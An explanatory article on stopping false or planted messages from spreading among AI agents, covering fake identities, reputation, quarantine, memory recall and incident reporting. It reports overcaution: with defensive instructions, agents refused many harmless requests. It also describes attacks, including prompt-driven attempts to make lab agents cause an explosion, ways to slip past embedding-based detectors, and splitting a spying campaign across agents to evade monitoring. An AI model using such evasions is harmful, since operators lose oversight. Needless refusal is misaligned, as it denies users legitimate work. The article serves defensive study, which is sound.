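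Maintaining fake personas takes work because somebody has to write their messages. A language model can do this, writing in a different style for each account and keeping all of them active for weeks. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), new identities are essentially free in an open network where an identity is just a public key.

Reputation is also less reliable when agents can easily create new identities. An agent with a bad record can abandon its name and start again, which researchers call whitewashing. If other agents respond by distrusting newcomers, an honest newcomer that finds a real leak will have trouble getting anyone to listen. An agent can also build trust by sharing accurate warnings, then use that trust to spread a single false one.

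Fake reviews already appear to be common. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents and reviewing their work, has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the rated agents there that offered a working service, and for 81% of them it flagged some of the feedback as coming from fake identities. Among the agents that also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged reviews lowered the median score by 15.9 points. *AgentValve* (2026) found that on each blockchain it measured, one review with a top score was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

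### What would make a reputation worth trusting?

One remedy is to limit each participant to one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate fake identities completely. But the authority has to make sure nobody gets two certificates, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks. For agents, the certificate would need to identify the owner, because one person may legitimately run fifty agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying each agent to a human principal in a way that other agents can see. A receiver could then count those fifty agents as one source.

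A network can also limit how much trust fake identities gain. Suppose honest agents have together extended $50 of credit to an attacker's accounts. If trust can pass only along these credit links, the attacker can create a thousand more accounts that vouch for each other, but they all share the same $50. *AgentValve* uses this principle to authorise payments.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to ratings. It uses records of 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, to rate each provider through chains of payments that start from providers the buyer already trusts. A fake account that no honest buyer has paid therefore has little influence. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that relies on similar buyers. But the payments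 averaged only about nine cents, so an attacker with a lot to gain might still be able to afford it.

Even an honestly earned reputation can go out of date. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with agents that change their code or behave differently across subjects. A score for an agent's warnings should therefore count for less when the agent's owner switches the model it runs on.

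*Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that financial penalties can change an agent's incentives where reputation is not enough. Suppose a competitor would earn $1,000 from a false warning about Tool X, with a 30% chance of being exposed. If every sender must put down a $5,000 deposit and forfeits it if caught lying, the average penalty for the false warning is $1,500, which is more than the competitor would gain.

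The same penalty could silence honest agents. Almost three-quarters of the warnings in the earlier example were honest false alarms, and an agent that lost $5,000 for each one would soon stop reporting. A fair system would have to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, and somebody would still have to test Tool X before the system could penalise either.

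## How can a network keep bad information from spreading?

Some false or planted messages will get past every check. An operator can still limit how many agents they reach, how long they last and how much of them remains once somebody discovers them. Most of these limits also slow down true warnings.

### Gateways, relay limits and delays

A message keeps spreading only if each affected agent passes it to more than one other agent on average. Cutting links between agents lowers that average. A gateway is more selective. It lets agents talk freely within their own group, but uses software to inspect, hold or drop messages to other groups.

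In the earlier example of coding and email agents, each affected agent passed a message to 0.7 agents in its own group and 0.4 in the other. If a gateway lets through a share g of the messages between groups, the total becomes 0.7 + 0.4g, which is below 1 when g is below 0.75. A total just below 1 gives little protection, though. A gateway that blocked 30% of the bad messages would stop the spread only after an average of 50 agents, while one that blocked 75% would stop it after 5.

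A relay limit caps how many times a message can be passed on, using a counter that software attaches to the message. If each affected agent affects 1.6 others, a limit of three hops holds the average outbreak to about nine agents, including the first. WhatsApp did something similar in April 2020, when it let users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. The company said the number of such messages then fell by 70%. The limit fails when an agent rewords the message, because the software then treats it as new and starts its counter at zero.

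Operators can also hold each message before delivering it. Suppose somebody needs five hours to discover that a warning is false. With a one-hour hold at each hop, the warning reaches about 26 agents in that time. If agents relay it every minute, it has 300 rounds to spread and will probably reach everyone. But a true warning about an attack in progress would also arrive hours late.

### The security tax

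Another option is to make the agents more resistant without changing the links between them. Peigné and colleagues tested four ways to do this in the simulated laboratory that their attacker tried to blow up. Two were instructions in every agent's system prompt. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to act against the spread. The other two were the false-memory "vaccines". In the passive version, agents remembered refusing a demand, and in the active version they also remembered warning others. The memories came from unrelated situations, such as a demand to send the laboratory's microscope to some address.

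The researchers ran 12 malicious prompts three times each on each of five OpenAI models, for 180 runs per defence. To measure cooperation, they gave six odd but harmless requests to each of 30 agents with an ordinary message history.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
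| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Both kinds of defence, instructions and examples, also reduced the number of messages in which agents went along with the attack. But only the instructions made agents less cooperative. With the active instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. Perhaps an example shows an agent what a bad request looks like, while a general instruction makes it suspicious of anything unusual.

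The vaccines' effects varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini avoided an explosion in half its runs both with no defence and with the passive vaccine, but in 86.1% of runs with the active vaccine. With GPT-3.5, the active vaccine did slightly worse than no defence. Across all the models, the active vaccine beat the passive one by 12 runs out of 180, which could be due to chance.

The cooperation test is also narrow. It measures whether one agent accepts a strange request, not whether the laboratory gets its work done. An agent that refuses and asks for a reason may hinder the team very little. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that their attacks were simple.

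Later work suggests that the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't fixed. Hagag and colleagues gave teams of GPT-4o agents both harmful and harmless browser tasks. Teams in which an orchestrator relayed all messages completed 31% of the harmful tasks and 97.6% of the harmless ones. When agents talked directly, those figures fell to 7% and 81%. When the directly connected agents also shared a full record of their work, they completed 8% of the harmful tasks and 97.6% of the harmless ones.

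However, no layout was safest everywhere. On coding tasks, agents working in a chain completed 42.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 17.5% under an orchestrator, even though a chain has very few links. The attacker was a malicious user, not an infected agent, so the rankings may differ for messages that spread.

### Cutting off suspect agents

Quarantine means removing a suspect agent's links so that its messages no longer reach the others. To choose which agent to cut off, several systems convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for agents whose messages don't fit those around them. Quarantine works best when one agent has many links. In tests of *BlindGuard* (2025) on teams with a central agent, cutting off that agent immediately protected most of the others. In one case the central agent was uninfected, but removing it still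 stopped the attack because the infected agent could reach the others only through it.

*SAIGuard* (2026) notes that most defences that detect compromised agents do so only after seeing an agent's output, when its neighbours may already have read it. Detectors can also miss a short malicious instruction inside a long, ordinary message. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes this to compressing whole sentences into one embedding, so its detector also examines individual tokens.

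Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, prove that a detector that scores message embeddings always lets through messages close enough to honest ones. Suppose the detector blocks messages that score below zero, every honest message scores at least γ, and moving an embedding by one unit changes the score by at most L. Then any message within a distance of γ/L from an honest one gets through. With γ = 2 and L = 4, that distance is 0.5. An attacker can stay within it by shifting its position a little each round, or by adding one line to a helpful message. It can also stir up disagreement among the honest agents, so that odd messages no longer stand out. Zhang and colleagues suggest also using the model's confidence in its own words. This signal fades as agents repeat the bad content, and fades faster in densely connected groups, so quarantine has to happen early,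 when there is least evidence for it.

An honest agent that is the first to notice a real leak will also sound different from the others, so a quarantined agent should still have a way to reach a human. Operators also need to deal with what a quarantined agent wrote earlier. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores the author and full change history with every memory, so an operator can isolate everything a particular agent wrote.

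### Independent checkers and human approval

Anderson argues that monitors should always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, which is still unusual. The operator then has to pay a second supplier and show it the agents' messages. Models from different companies also share many errors, so the monitor's judgment is only partly independent.

A check is even less independent if the checker reads the same memory as the agent it is checking. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) had an agent carry out a task while a reviewer, which was not shown the agent's decision, looked up the policy in their shared memory. The memory still returned a rule that the organisation had withdrawn. When the agent followed that rule, the reviewer chose the same unsafe action 96.3% of the time. This was partly because the agent had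 recorded its decision in the memory. Without that record, the figure was 81.7%.

Human approval can protect an agent's most important files. Zha and Wang propose sealing the configuration files that an agent loads automatically and keeping free-form summaries out of trusted memory. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, holds new entries in a queue until a person approves, rejects or merges them.

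Human approval is practical for a change to a standing rule, but not for every message. At a minute each, a person would need about 1,050 hours to read the roughly 63,000 entries that OpenAI's agents left on their message board.

### Expiry dates

Stored lessons go out of date as tools and policies change. An expiry date removes them even if nobody notices they are wrong. A lesson such as "Tool X leaks passwords" is best set to expire after an event, such as the release of a new version, when an agent has to test the tool again.

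Some systems use gradual decay instead. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory's relevance with a Weibull curve,

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, η sets how fast it fades and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system prunes or archives a memory when w falls below a threshold. With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, an unused memory lasts 69 days. But a false rule that an agent looks up every week never falls below 0.79, so the errors that agents rely on most are the ones that never expire.

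*When to Forget* (2026) instead tracks how often tasks succeed after an agent retrieves a memory. The paper acknowledges that this measures association, not causation. A memory that needlessly bans Tool X could have a high success rate if agents can complete their tasks without the tool.

If shared warnings expire, true ones are lost too, and somebody has to rediscover the danger. *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system in which groups of agents share what they learn in an open world, avoids this by never letting lessons from deaths and misleading clues go stale with time. That is reasonable for a permanent hazard, but a mistaken lesson would last just as long.

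### Recalling a false rule

Suppose Mira reads a false post saying that Tool X, which makes the nightly backups, leaks passwords. The rule then passes through three memories.

| Entry | Whose memory | Text | Written from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | Don't use Tool X. It leaks passwords. | The post |
| 2 | Doug | Don't give the backup program any passwords. | Entry 1 |
| 3 | Flux | Nightly backups are off. The disk is 80% full. | Entry 2 and a disk report |

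A week later Andy tests the tool thoroughly and finds no leak. Without the last column, Andy can search the memories for "Tool X", but the search finds only entry 1. Deleting that entry doesn't turn the backups back on, and Doug may later repeat the advice to Mira, who saves it again.

With the last column, software can follow the links from the post to all three entries. It withdraws the first two. The third also contains a correct fact about the disk, so a person keeps that sentence and removes the other. Andy can then restart the backups, but nobody can recreate the ones the agents skipped. If Doug had also run its own test, the record would list that test as a second source, and Andy would have to examine it before withdrawing entry 2.

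*memorywire* tested seven ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 planted bad entries. The score rewards removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, scoring 0.64 out of 1. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 because the planted entries read like ordinary facts. No automatic method short of wiping the memory could remove a bad instruction inside an otherwise good entry, so the tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

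Recording who wrote each entry is not enough. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) notes that when an agent summarises an untrusted page, the summary carries the agent's own valid signature. The paper's system also records which earlier entries influenced each new one, but it has to estimate this influence, and the estimates can weaken along a chain. In one simulation, link strength was 0.9 at the first hop and fell by 30% with each further hop. With a cut-off of 0.3, the system would catch the fourth link, at 0.31, but miss the fifth, at 0.22. A lower cut-off would catch more copies of the bad information but also withdraw more entries that had little to do with it.

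*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared full tracing with labels on individual entries. In 450 tasks that involved withdrawn information, agents with labels alone took the forbidden action 39% of the time, and agents with full tracing never did. Full tracing did not reduce success on ordinary tasks. However, the tasks were synthetic and came with accurate records of where everything originated, which real memories often lack.

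Agents also have to stop using information once it is withdrawn. Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it, so that auditors can later see what an agent knew. Shen and colleagues tested five such systems with nine models. Two of the systems returned a withdrawn rule every time and ranked it above its replacement, though one did so only with its default filter switched off. Agents then took an unsafe action in 43.1% of trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, since nothing in the text showed which fact was outdated. Software that removed the marked entries before the agent read them lowered the rate to zero.

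Even that filter failed once agents had written down their own conclusions. When the researchers saved an agent's decision as an explicit record, 72% of the next agents took the unsafe action, although the filter had removed the original rule. When the memory system processed the decision as usual, it discarded most of these notes, and only 7.5% took the action. A recall therefore has to cover agents' conclusions from a rule as well as copies of it. A recall can't remove notes from ordinary files or undo a model's training on the text.

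### Open exchange or a central registry?

If any agent can warn any other, a warning can spread within minutes, and nobody can suppress it by controlling one office. But no one is responsible for its accuracy, and a correction has to reach every copy. In a central registry, named people check each warning and can correct it in one place, but this is slower and everyone depends on them.

Software security has had a central registry, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, since 1999. It gives each publicly known flaw a number and lists the affected products. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme with government funding, and hundreds of companies and other organisations can issue numbers. Researchers normally tell the software's maker about a flaw before publishing it, so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. Agents that broadcast "Tool X leaks passwords"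 give the maker no time to fix the flaw before attackers can learn of it.

The registry can spread errors too. In 2023 Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the download tool curl, found that someone had registered an old, harmless bug as a vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity ratings to CVE entries, had scored it 9.8 out of 10. Because the score was in a shared database rather than in thousands of private notes, Stenberg had somewhere to object, and after the database lowered the score, anyone who looked up the bug's CVE number could see the correction.

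The system also has weaknesses. In 2024 the database fell behind and left thousands of flaws unanalyzed. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its CVE contract was about to run out, and the government extended it only at the last moment.

CVE also separates facts from orders. An entry records that a flaw exists but doesn't require anyone to stop using the product. A separate American list covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and a 2021 directive ordered federal civilian agencies to fix those by set dates. The directive binds those agencies because the government has authority over them, but a private company can treat the list as advice. A registry for agents could work the same way, publishing evidence about Tool X and leaving each principal to decide what its agents do. If agents obeyed the registry automatically, anyone who broke into it could control them all, much as the outsider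 who edited Ash's constitution controlled Ash.

The comparison with software flaws is limited because a flaw stays the same until somebody changes the code, while the wording of a planted message can change each time it passes between agents. Many warnings between agents also concern a person's conduct or a suspicious request, which nobody can reproduce in a laboratory.

The two approaches can also be combined. Agents could share unconfirmed warnings immediately, with their evidence and a short expiry date, and the registry could later confirm or withdraw them. A false alarm would then expire unless the registry confirmed it. Some protection would be lost, because a true warning would also expire if a backlog kept the registry from confirming it in time.

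### Reporting incidents between agents

Developers mostly monitor one agent at a time, and Anderson knows of no current protocol for monitoring several together. Attackers have already exploited this gap. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and given them to separate Claude agents. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was. Anderson also found very few tests of groups of agents in the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

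NIST's ten principles for agent identity would help investigators, but they are guidance and don't require anyone to report an incident.

Some laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice under the Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity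 breach.

These rules depend mainly on how much harm a model has done or might do, not on how far a message has spread. If a false rule reached a thousand agents and their operators removed it before anyone was hurt, the developer would probably have nothing to report, even if other operators' agents still had the rule in memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, lists what an investigator of such a failure needs: the agent responsible, the step at which it went wrong, the type of error, the message it passed on, and what would have happened otherwise. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so operators at other companies could not use them to search their own agents' memories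 for the same message.
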